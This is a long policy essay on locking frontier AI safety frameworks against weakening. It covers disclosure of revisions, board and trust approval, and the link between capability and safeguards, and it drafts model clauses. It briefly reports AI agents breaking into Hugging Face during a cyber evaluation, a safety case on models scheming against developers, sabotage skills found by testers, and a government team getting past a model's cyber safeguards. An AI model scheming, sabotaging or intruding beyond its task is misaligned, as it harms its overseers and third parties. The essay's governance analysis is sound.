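Microsoft's 2026 revision is a small example. The company had promised to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve, and the revision changed this to at least every twelve months. Zhu records that the changelog describes the change as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". That reason may well be true, but nobody could learn from it that the interval had doubled. An enumerated entry would be about as short: "Framework review: from every six months to at least every twelve (weaker)."

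The post that Anthropic (2026) published with version 3.0 is a larger example. It offers "some of the thinking behind the changes", and Zhu agrees that it explains at length why the company loosened its unilateral commitments. But by Zhu's strict count, readers could not have identified 58 of the 86 material changes from Anthropic's account.

California's requirement that companies justify revisions has not obviously helped. In the study, the strict rate was 60% for the three revisions finished before the law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five finished afterwards. Eight revisions are far too few to show the law's effect, but having to justify revisions gives companies little reason to write longer lists.

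Readers still need to know the reasons for each revision. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. They found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weakening unless companies publish change logs and explain the changes. Holden Karnofsky hopes people will judge each revision on its merits, which also requires them to know what changed and why.

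Zhu therefore proposes an enumeration duty, under which the developer would list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Zhu thinks a redline satisfies this duty automatically. The revision Zhu traced suggests asking for both a redline and a list, because a redline shows changes the company leaves off its list, and the list gives the direction of changes that are hard to interpret from marked text.

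### The five questions

A duty to announce changes remains valuable on almost any view of how AI will develop. An accurate list of changes is as useful to someone who thinks the current frameworks are too strict as to someone who thinks they are too weak.

Competition matters a little more, because a company that says when it has weakened its framework will look worse than a rival that changes its own without comment, as xAI has done four times. This hurts the company's reputation but doesn't reduce what the public gains from the disclosure.

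Publishing the files is easy, but listing every material change is harder because careful people may disagree about which changes are material. A company could therefore break a locked promise by honest mistake. A drafter can address this by making the redline the strict duty and allowing the company to correct the list promptly when someone points out an omission.

Outsiders can see a breach by comparing two files, as long as they have both. Zhu had to get fourteen of the study's documents from the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, and could not retrieve three other known versions. The promise to keep old versions available should be locked too, because outsiders need those versions to check the other promises.

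The rule's weaker point is that a company could make it ineffective without amending it. There are several ways to do this, and companies have already taken some of these steps, though not necessarily to hide anything.

### Objections to locking disclosure

Security is a good reason to withhold details of a revision only if the company has never published the text, or published it and later found it to be dangerous. A list of changes could draw an attacker's attention to defences the company has dropped, but anyone with two public versions of a framework could produce the same list in a minute. California lets developers redact text to protect public safety or cybersecurity, provided that they describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years. Anthropic has a similar rule for its Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its current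 models. It discloses that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. A company could redact revisions to its framework in the same way and still disclose whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment.

Disclosure also takes work, mostly in listing the changes, since software can make the redline. The eight revisions with an account averaged 49 material changes, and the people who drafted a revision could probably describe that many in a few days. Zhu's use of a language model for the first pass suggests they could get a rough draft much sooner. A duty to list changes might discourage a company from making small improvements, but the company can group harmless corrections into one revision.

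A more serious difficulty is that when a company rewrites its whole framework, a redline marks nearly every line, so readers can't easily pick out the important changes. Putting the texts side by side doesn't entirely solve this. METR renumbered and reworded many sections of its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, between the August and November versions, so readers of the available comparison still have to match the passages themselves. After a rewrite, the company needs to account for every commitment in the old text, including those with no successor in the new one.

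Publishing a revision exposes a weakening but doesn't prevent it. In 2026 Meta changed its response to a high-risk result from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and its changelog said so. A disclosure lock would not have changed that decision. It can only let employees, customers, regulators and journalists respond, which has some value if these frameworks are enforced mainly by public anger. They can respond more effectively if they hear before the revision takes effect, but California's 30-day period runs after the modification. A notice period would help, but its length is a parameter, and a company may sometimes need to tighten a rule overnight. A drafter could therefore lock the requirement to publish by the effective date and leave any longer notice period open to revision.

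The hardest objection to answer is that a developer that has to label every weakening has a reason to make vaguer promises, which it can reinterpret without editing them. Stelling and colleagues already find that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development. Disclosure can't stop a company from starting out vague, but it does reveal when a company replaces a precise promise with a vague one, as Google DeepMind did when it removed the figure of a twofold speed-up from its threshold for AI research. In its announcement, the company said only that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

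### A model clause

The following clause is short enough to lock. It includes the company's reasons, because readers need both the list and the explanation.

> The company publishes every revision of this framework by the day it takes effect, with a version number, the date, a redline against the previous version, and a list of all material changes. Any alteration to a published file is a revision, and all versions stay on the company's public website. A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, trigger, actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. Each entry in the list gives the old and new wording, the reason, and whether the company has added, strengthened, weakened, moved or removed the commitment. If the revision reorganises the text, the list accounts for every commitment in the old version. A commitment that moves to another document counts as removed, unless that document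 is public and this clause applies to it. The company may redact only text that the law forbids it to publish or that would help someone cause serious harm. It marks and explains each redaction, and still lists the change and its direction. Nobody may amend, suspend or remove this clause, including this sentence, and any document that replaces this framework must contain this clause.

The clause does not allow redactions for trade secrets, although California's law does. A company does not have to put trade secrets in its safety framework, and it could easily abuse such an exception.

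The last item forbids even amendments that would require more disclosure. If the company could add duties to a locked clause, it could never remove the ones that turned out badly. It can make further promises about disclosure elsewhere in the framework, where it can still revise them.

### Ways round the clause

The simplest way to evade disclosure is to replace a file and keep its label. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced this way. Most of the changes were harmless, such as a corrected surname or a repaired link. But in March 2025 Meta kept the version number while replacing its framework with one that no longer covered models that merely match the most capable ones. Under item 4, such a swap counts as a revision. Outsiders can detect one by recording a file's hash, a short string of characters computed from its contents, and checking later whether it has changed. Zhu has published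 hashes for the whole collection.

A company can also move a commitment into another document, where it may be weaker or easier to change. Zhu found eight such moves, six of them silent on the strict measure. One moved Anthropic's security audit commitments to a separate compliance document. Item 5 allows such moves but removes the advantage of making them quietly.

Vague summaries are harder to rule out. A company could combine six changes in one entry, or describe a weakening as a clarification. Having to quote the old and new wording makes this riskier for the company, because readers can check whether the description is fair. The company might also leave a change off the list because it decides the change isn't material, but the redline would still show it. The redline is much less useful after a complete rewrite, so that is when a dishonest or careless list would be hardest to catch.

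The clause doesn't cover changes in interpretation, such as a decision that the newest model is not a "frontier model". A drafter could extend item 4 to written interpretations, which would require the company to publish each one as a revision. Unwritten interpretations would still not be covered, and outsiders would probably learn of them only from an employee or from the company's later conduct.

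## Locking who must approve a change

Unlike a disclosure rule, an approval rule can sometimes stop a company from weakening its framework, because someone other than the people who want the change has to agree to it.

### Who approves changes now

Anthropic's board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which is stricter than some other companies' rules. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group reviewed proposed changes and advised the company's leaders, who made the decision. The board could reverse that decision. Microsoft's 2025 framework asked only that its Chief Responsible AI Officer review updates before the company adopted them. Microsoft revised its framework in 2026 and OpenAI began rewriting its own in August, so these rules may have changed.

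Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the trust has more power over some smaller decisions than over the policy itself.

| Decision | Who decides | What the trust can do |
|---|---|---|
| Change the policy | The board | Give its view |
| Approve an ordinary Risk Report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Read it afterwards, as the board does |
| Approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | The board and the trust | Refuse |
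| Choose external reviewers | Anthropic, after consulting the board | Refuse |
| Hold an extra external review of a Risk Report | The trust | Require it |

In a marginal-risk argument, a company claims that its models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. A company that is behind on safeguards has a strong motive to believe this, which is a good reason to have someone else check the argument. But the check applies only if the argument "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves the ordinary reports, also interprets the policy and so could decide whether that condition is met.

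The trust gained its powers over external review in April 2026, in version 3.2. These powers are only as secure as the rest of the document, because the board could consult the trustees about removing their veto and then remove it over their objections.

The approval rule is also limited to changes in the policy. The policy names no approver for changes to the goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and the rule does not apply to decisions made under the policy. For example, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Anthropic can end that pause without amending the policy, so the approval rule gives the board no vote on it.

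### What each form of approval adds

*Notice* means that a body hears of a change before it takes effect. This helps mainly when the body has some other power to use in the meantime. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by loops, a writer on the forum LessWrong, describes the company's certificate of incorporation shortly before it went public. The certificate required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that the trust could try to stop them through the directors it elects.

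*Consultation* also requires the company to ask for advice before making a change. The company has to explain its proposal to people who may disagree, which sometimes improves the proposal. But if the advice stays private, the company can ignore it with few consequences.

*Consent* lets the other body refuse a change. It can also affect proposals that never reach a vote, because executives will usually drop or soften a change they expect the body to reject.

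A *supermajority* requirement lets a minority of the approvers block a change. Under simple majority rule, it takes four directors on a full seven-member board to pass or block a change. If the rule required five votes, any three directors could block a change, including a good one.

A *waiting period* gives staff and outsiders time to object to a change, though not a vote on it, and may outlast the commercial emergency that prompted the change. Its length should be chosen carefully. Anthropic's five 2026 versions of its framework took effect 37, 27, 27 and 43 days apart, so a 30-day wait would have been longer than two of those intervals. The company could still have made the same revisions by grouping them or letting the waits overlap.

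Under an *outside veto*, a change needs the consent of someone the company can neither appoint nor remove. This is the strongest form and the hardest to arrange. California's law doesn't create one, since developers don't need anyone's permission to change their frameworks.

### Whether approval protects the content

Anthropic already required board approval for changes to its framework in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause. The company therefore made its largest weakening of the framework under the kind of rule a drafter might now want to lock.

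The board may still have done its duty. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Under the rule, directors had to judge a proposal on its merits but did not have to defend the old text. Outsiders also can't see how many worse proposals executives abandoned because they would have had to take them to the board.

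A right of consent for the trustees would have helped only if they had objected, or if Anthropic had softened the rewrite to avoid an objection. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive, still defends the changes, arguing that the company needed flexibility. The trustees might well have found that argument persuasive.

A second approver is most useful when it judges differently from the first. Suppose, using invented figures, that a board approves 80% of the self-serving revisions it receives, and a trust would approve 80% of them too. If the two judge independently, 64% get past both, but if the trust always agrees with the board, 80% still get through and the second vote only adds delay. Anthropic's trust elects most of the board, so the two probably think alike on many questions, and the benefit would fall between these two cases.

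An approval rule is still a reasonable candidate for a lock, because it is easy to keep and stops executives from rewriting their own obligations alone. It also makes identifiable people responsible for the result. But outsiders can't see a boardroom vote, so they can notice a breach only if the company publishes the outcome. And whoever chooses the approvers can make the rule meaningless without amending it.

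### Who chooses the approvers

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust elects and removes a majority of the directors through a special class of stock. Through a company they own, the seven founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. As long as a majority of the founders agree on how to vote, ordinary investors therefore can't elect anyone against their wishes. Otherwise, the share generally follows the votes of ordinary shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

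The trustees choose their own successors. This keeps executives out of the process but also lets trustees who have become lax appoint equally lax replacements.

The company can also check the trust. One of the four directors the trust elects holds a "designated" seat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, reports that the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat, or the trust's decision to remove the director without cause, and put the question to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

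Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks suited to good governance rather than AI safety. Its four members in late October were a global health expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, a national security specialist and a Harvard physicist. The objection has some force, because a change to a capability threshold can look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the tests. But trustees can hire technical advisers, and it is harder for them to delegate the job of refusing a change.

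A vacancy on the board can affect who decides on a change. The board has lacked one of its trust-elected directors since May 2026, which left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders, so votes can tie. Under the pre-listing rules that loops describes, the chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest. If that rule survived the listing, he could both propose a change to the safety policy and cast the deciding vote for it.

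Approvers also need to be able to refuse a change without losing their positions. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, but he returned four days later after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. That dispute was not about amending a safety framework, but it suggests that formal powers may not withstand such pressure. Employees could side with management again, and at Anthropic their vote would settle a contested appointment.

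### What the approvers know and whom they serve

Directors and trustees learn about a proposed change largely from the people proposing it. Anthropic now promises the trust regular briefings on training, evaluations and safeguards, and it gives the board quarterly updates on reported staff violations of the policy. The trust can also demand an external review of a Risk Report, but it has no right to demand one of a proposed change to the policy, where independent advice would be most useful to it.

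Anthropic already has a demanding definition of independence for external reviewers. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individuals who carry out the review can have a financial interest in the company. The individuals also cannot be related to, live with or be in a relationship with anyone at Anthropic. Few boards could pass this test, since directors commonly receive shares as part of their pay. The trust fits better because Anthropic intends its trustees to be financially disinterested.

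Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. They can therefore reject a profitable weakening of the safety framework without having to show that refusing is best for the share price, but they can also approve one if they think a stronger company will do more good. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that this legal form permits such balancing but does not make directors directly accountable to the public, and gives that lack of accountability as a reason for creating the trust.

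The November listing left that balancing duty in place, but it added a share price that reacts every day to delayed releases. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put growing pressure on the company's governance. If changes can be approved without trustee consent, resisting that pressure depends entirely on the directors.

### How the trust itself can change

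A lock that depends on the trust's consent is only as durable as the trust, which can itself be amended. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to do this. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board. Finally, a supermajority of shareholders could act without the trustees, as a safeguard in case the trust misused its power. The required supermajority was to grow over time, as the technology became more powerful.

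It is unclear how much of this still applies. In October 2026, loops found no provision in the certificate of incorporation that let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also reported that the trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms.

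If the shareholder route survived the listing, and if the founders' 50.1% counts towards it, no supermajority can form without them. The founders would need about a third of the other shareholders' votes to reach two thirds of the total, and about 70% of them to reach 85%. Both thresholds are illustrative. On these assumptions, the trust is fairly safe from outside investors but much less safe from founders with investor support.

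Anthropic has also planned for when most of the founders have gone and their special share no longer exists. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so replacing a majority through ordinary elections would take at least two rounds. New owners who wanted directors willing to rewrite a framework would therefore face a long wait.

### A model clause

The drafter has to decide whether every change needs the same approval. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February, in April and July, and admits that it has been hard to define. Requiring the trust's consent for every revision of this kind would slow good-faith corrections and might teach the trustees to approve changes without reading them. It makes more sense to require a board vote for all changes and the trust's consent only for those that weaken a commitment.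 Companies often describe weaker commitments as clarifications, so the trust has to decide which changes need its consent.

> No change to this framework takes effect until the board has voted for it. The Trust decides whether a change weakens a commitment, and a change that does also needs the Trust's consent. Nobody who proposed a change may vote on it. Moving a commitment to another document, or adopting an interpretation that narrows it, counts as a change. At least fourteen days before they decide, directors and trustees receive the redline, a list of material changes and any written objections from staff. They may take independent advice at the company's expense. With the revision, the company publishes each body's decision, the vote count and any dissent that a member wants to make public. The chief executive may tighten a commitment immediately, but the change lapses after sixty days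 unless the board approves it. Failure to respond does not count as consent. If the Trust ceases to exist or loses its independence, its role passes to a body whose members have no financial interest in the company and whom the company's executives can neither appoint nor remove. Until such a body exists, no weakening takes effect. Nobody may amend, suspend or remove this clause, including this sentence, and any document that replaces this framework must contain it.

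The periods of fourteen and sixty days could be different, but the clause specifies them because otherwise a company could give its trustees only a few hours to read a complete rewrite. A drafter who worries about fixing the numbers could let the board and the Trust change them jointly within stated limits. A company without a trust would have to create or appoint an independent body before adopting the clause, which is a real obstacle for most developers.

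Item 6 carries the greatest risk. If the trustees quarrel, or too many seats fall vacant, the company could be stuck with a rule that everyone agrees is harmful. Treating silence as consent would avoid this, but it would give anyone who wanted a weaker framework a reason to keep the seats empty. Blocking only changes that weaken the framework would limit the damage, since the company could still add safeguards and correct errors the Trust had already agreed were harmless.

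The clause doesn't protect against a change in the trust's membership. Shareholders who could amend the trust agreement could install more agreeable trustees, who would then agree to weaken the framework without violating any item. A framework can't prevent this, because the rules for choosing trustees are in legal documents that rank above it.

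## Locking the link between capability and safeguards

Directors and trustees could follow every approval rule and still vote for a framework that requires almost nothing. To prevent this, a drafter has to lock some of the framework's content. The best candidate is the link between capability and safeguards, the rule that a more dangerous model must have stronger protection before the company trains it further or uses it.

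The rule that more dangerous capabilities require stronger safeguards should be locked. The company should be free to correct particular thresholds and safeguards, as long as they still follow that rule.

### The case for locking it

Without a link between capability and safeguards, a framework only requires testing and reporting. A company could measure its models carefully, publish the results, and still add no safeguards before releasing a model it believed to be dangerous. The idea of a threshold also depends on the link. Anthropic's 2025 policy defined a capability threshold partly by the need to upgrade safeguards once a model reached it.

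Two models from April 2026 show why having a threshold matters. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares them on TLO, a test of cyberattack skills. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the test in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI rated it High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical, and introduced safeguards and an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts but triggered no procedure under Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. Anthropic could still choose to take precautions, but the policy did not require them.

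Version 2.2 of that policy listed capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, with cyber operations as the only entry. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep such a list, and Zhu found no mention of this in the company's account of the revision. A locked link must therefore cover every serious danger the company knows about, because otherwise the company can avoid the link by not setting a threshold for a danger.

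The link may also lead a company to accept large costs. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: early evidence that Astra might be Critical, and the break-in at Hugging Face. The new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin. OpenAI might have done much of this because of the break-in alone, even without a threshold.

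### Three ways to write the link

| Form | What the company promises | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | To install named controls | Anthropic's early AI Safety Levels | The controls become outdated |
| Required outcome | To reach a stated degree of protection | Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy | The company may be unable to reach it |
| Required argument | To show publicly that the risk is contained | Version 3.0's recommendations to the industry | Someone has to judge the argument |

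Anthropic has moved through these forms in order. Its early policies defined AI Safety Levels with lists of required controls, which made breaches fairly easy to see. In 2024 it replaced much of this detail with required outcomes. Under version 2.2 of the policy, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons needed safeguards at the third level, ASL-3. Anthropic had to show that its defences would withstand persistent attempts at misuse and that the model was "highly protected" against most attackers trying to steal it.

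A required outcome is harder to satisfy with token measures than a list of required safeguards, but a company can still weaken it by narrowing what it covers. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, whereas the previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that neither group added much to the risks in question. That may be right, but the change lowered the level of security needed to count as "highly protected".

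In version 3.0, Anthropic called lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and switched to arguments. For example, a developer whose model could help beginners make chemical or biological weapons should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument will probably need evidence that users can't reliably trick the model and that thieves can't easily steal it.

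Anthropic also weakened the rule. Making the strong argument is now a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It promises to hold itself to this recommendation only in limited circumstances that depend on its rivals. It promises unconditionally to publish Risk Reports that explain whether it thinks it has crossed a threshold, whether it meets the recommended standard, and why the benefits justify the risks. It may go ahead even if the reasoning in those reports falls short of the standard.

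These two changes did not have to go together, since a company could promise to make a strong argument before every release. That promise is the best one to lock because the argument stays useful when the safeguards change. OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that other dangerous industries use.

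A safety argument protects people only if it affects a decision. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not scheme, or secretly work against their developers. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the argument in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research. A locked rule should therefore require the company to make the argument before it acts and to name the decision it supports.

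### How a company can empty the link

A company can keep the link word for word and still weaken it by changing the threshold. Google DeepMind did so when it dropped the example of a twofold speed-up from its threshold for AI research. The old text covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up progress substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", while the new text compares progress only with "historical rates". The change made it harder for outsiders to show that a model had crossed the threshold, though it didn't necessarily raise the threshold, since someone could call a smaller speed-up substantial.

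Google DeepMind also removed the words "can or", so the new text covers only a model that *has been* used to speed up research. This may matter more than the missing number, because a threshold that a model crosses only through use can't trigger protection before the first use.

xAI's framework shows both the value of a number and its limits. In August 2025 the company ruled out deploying models that lied at least half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, as Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. xAI's explanation was that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model scored 49%, just inside the limit. In June 2026, as Zhu records, xAI replaced the number with a general test of whether risks are acceptable.

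The figure made the August release easy to criticise, which supports the advice in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic should adopt quantitative thresholds tied to risk. But locking a number would soon cause problems. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance because they could miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early, and its best tests kept changing. The numbers should therefore stay in the part of the framework that can be amended, while the lock can prevent a company from moving a threshold for a model that is about to cross it.

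A company can also decide that a model doesn't need a new assessment. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. Gallagher reports that a spokesperson first said the older model's evaluations applied, then said Google had also run further evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on a new model.

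How much the link covers depends on what counts as deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, use inside the company and release to the public. A link that applied only to public release would not cover research or internal use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, which many people would not call deployment.

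### OpenAI's reading of its own safeguards

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, that rating called for safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's wishes) before large-scale internal use.

In the system card, a report on the model's abilities and safeguards, OpenAI said that it monitored internal use only after the fact. It conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it shows that its protections are sufficient. But it called the framework "ambiguous" and wrote that the intended meaning was to require misalignment safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI had no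 evidence that the model had this ability, but it lacked a robust test for it and relied on indirect ones.

Two entries give some support to OpenAI's reading. The entry for High cyber capability lists the risk and the safeguards in separate columns, and the risk column describes a model that escapes OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A separate entry on autonomy calls for a misalignment report if a model is also High or Critical in one of the main risk areas. That requirement would add little for cybersecurity if every model rated High there already needed safeguards against misalignment.

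The critics still have the better argument, because the safeguards column makes no exception for models without autonomy. Elsewhere, the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. OpenAI would therefore show low autonomy in a Safeguards Report, so low autonomy makes little sense as a reason not to write one. Gallagher notes that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, also concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

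The evidence on autonomy was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a different test of multi-stage attacks. Another outside tester, Apollo Research, found little deception but strong sabotage skills, and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do.

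In the same document, OpenAI applied the High rating for cyber capability because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but proceeded as if the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it could not reliably measure. A locked rule for doubtful cases would have required OpenAI to treat the model as having both capabilities.

OpenAI disclosed its interpretation, so others could challenge it. But it announced the narrower reading in a system card and promised to add it to the framework later, so there was no revision for anyone to approve. Under the approval clause proposed above, this reading would have counted as a change, but OpenAI had no such clause and no outside body that could settle the dispute before release.

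### Costly consequences and the grey zone

Holden Karnofsky's main objection to a strict link is that it distorts risk assessment. If concluding that a model is dangerous would force a company to slow down while its rivals carry on, everyone at the company has a reason to avoid that conclusion. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result.

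The pressure came from thresholds that Anthropic had not yet reached, such as a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research. Reaching them would require enough security to stop state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to build that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He also thinks staff can report risks more honestly if the company has not tied severe consequences to particular conclusions.

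His objection is strongest in the grey zone, where a company can no longer show that a risk is low but can't show that it is high. Anthropic entered this zone in May 2025, when it adopted ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model was safe without them. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects such periods to be long. A company that stopped work at the start of one would have little evidence to persuade governments or rivals to follow.

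Anthropic had foreseen this problem in its 2025 policy, which required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. In a footnote, the company acknowledged that it might apply safeguards for a substantial period to models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

Whether that is sensible depends mostly on what the protection costs. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm it would then do without protection, *r* the share of the harm that the protection prevents, and *K* the cost of the protection. Protecting is worthwhile when

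*prH* > *K*

In an invented example, the chance of danger is 10%, the harm would be 100 and a safeguard would prevent 80% of it, so the safeguard's expected benefit is 8. A filter that imposes a burden of 2 on the same scale is clearly worth having, but a long halt that imposes a burden of 30 is not, even if it prevents just as much harm. The halt would be worthwhile only if the chance of danger were above 37.5%.

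Karnofsky's objection therefore applies mainly to thresholds where the only adequate protection amounts to stopping. Staff would have less reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold if the drafter divided a large jump into several smaller ones, each with protection the company could build in time. For example, an early threshold might call for closer monitoring, and a later one for isolating the model from the internet.

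Removing the consequences would not make assessments neutral either. A finding of high risk can still alarm customers and draw regulators' attention. At Anthropic, it can also lead to a marginal-risk argument, which the board and the trust would have to approve. That is much less burdensome than a pause, but it still gives executives a reason to prefer a lower estimate.

### Who should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold

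A better reply to Karnofsky is to give the decision to someone outside the company. Anthropic thinks the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably to have third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer usually make that judgement about its own models.

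Outside testers can already find important problems before a release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent about ten hours trying to get past the safeguards of GPT-5.3-Codex and found a single method that worked on 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests, given up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI knew that such methods could exist but judged the remaining risk acceptable, partly because it expected to detect people who used them. The decision about how to respond to the institute's result was OpenAI's.

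Few organisations could take over the decision. Anthropic describes external review of its Risk Reports as an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it. A reviewer may be too lenient if it depends on the company for work or access, or too strict if it loses nothing from delay. Outside reviewers also need a rule for cases in the grey zone, just as the company does. An overcautious reviewer does less harm if a finding of danger leads to more protection rather than an automatic halt.

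### A model clause

The clause below always requires the company to provide *stronger* protection, though the company may not always be able to provide *sufficient* protection. The framework's rule on pausing should cover what the company must do in that case.

> For every kind of catastrophic harm the company has reason to think its models could cause, this framework defines levels of capability, each requiring stronger protection than the one below. The company assesses each model before it begins a new stage of training, gives the model access to outside systems, uses it internally or releases it. If the company cannot show that a model is below a level, the model counts as having reached it. The company puts the required protection in place before it takes any of these steps. It also gives an outside reviewer a written argument that the protection contains the danger, or a statement that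 it cannot make such an argument. If it cannot, the framework's rule on pausing applies. The company identifies in the argument or statement the decision it concerns, and publishes it within ninety days or on release, whichever comes first. The reviewer has full access to the evidence and no financial interest in the company, and decides whether a model has reached a level and what this clause means. Until the reviewer decides, the more protective answer applies. The company may redefine levels and replace safeguards, but a change that reduces protection does not apply to models already in training unless the reviewer agrees. Nobody may amend, suspend or remove this clause, including this sentence, and any document that replaces this framework must contain it.

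Delaying publication lets the company briefly keep an unreleased model secret. The rule about models already in training would be a small burden on a company that starts new models often, because a justified relaxation would apply to the next model. The rule would have prevented OpenAI from using its August rewrite to reduce its obligations for Astra, unless an outside reviewer had agreed.

*Changing facts.* The clause would remain useful under most views of AI, because people who disagree about which models are dangerous can agree that people need protection from the dangerous ones. They may still disagree about what protects people. OpenAI gives vetted security specialists more access to its models' cyber skills so that they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. "Protection" should include such measures, so the clause doesn't require the company to restrict access.

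A company's safeguards do less good if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its safeguards in that situation if it acknowledges the change publicly, the overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. A company bound by the clause could still write a similar provision into the open part of its framework, but the provision would apply to models already in training only with the reviewer's consent.

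A company can nearly always keep a commitment to add some protection and say honestly whether it is enough, but it may have more trouble finding a qualified reviewer. Until it finds one, the more protective answer applies, so the company would still have a rule to follow, though a mistaken threshold could become expensive.

Outsiders can check whether the company has published its arguments, but they can't see every training run or internal use, so they would depend on the reviewer and on employees to report a missing assessment.

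The clause is weakest against evasion. A company could define capability levels that no model will reach for years, or add a trivial safeguard and call the protection stronger. The reviewer could reject a plainly evasive reading but has no power to write better levels.

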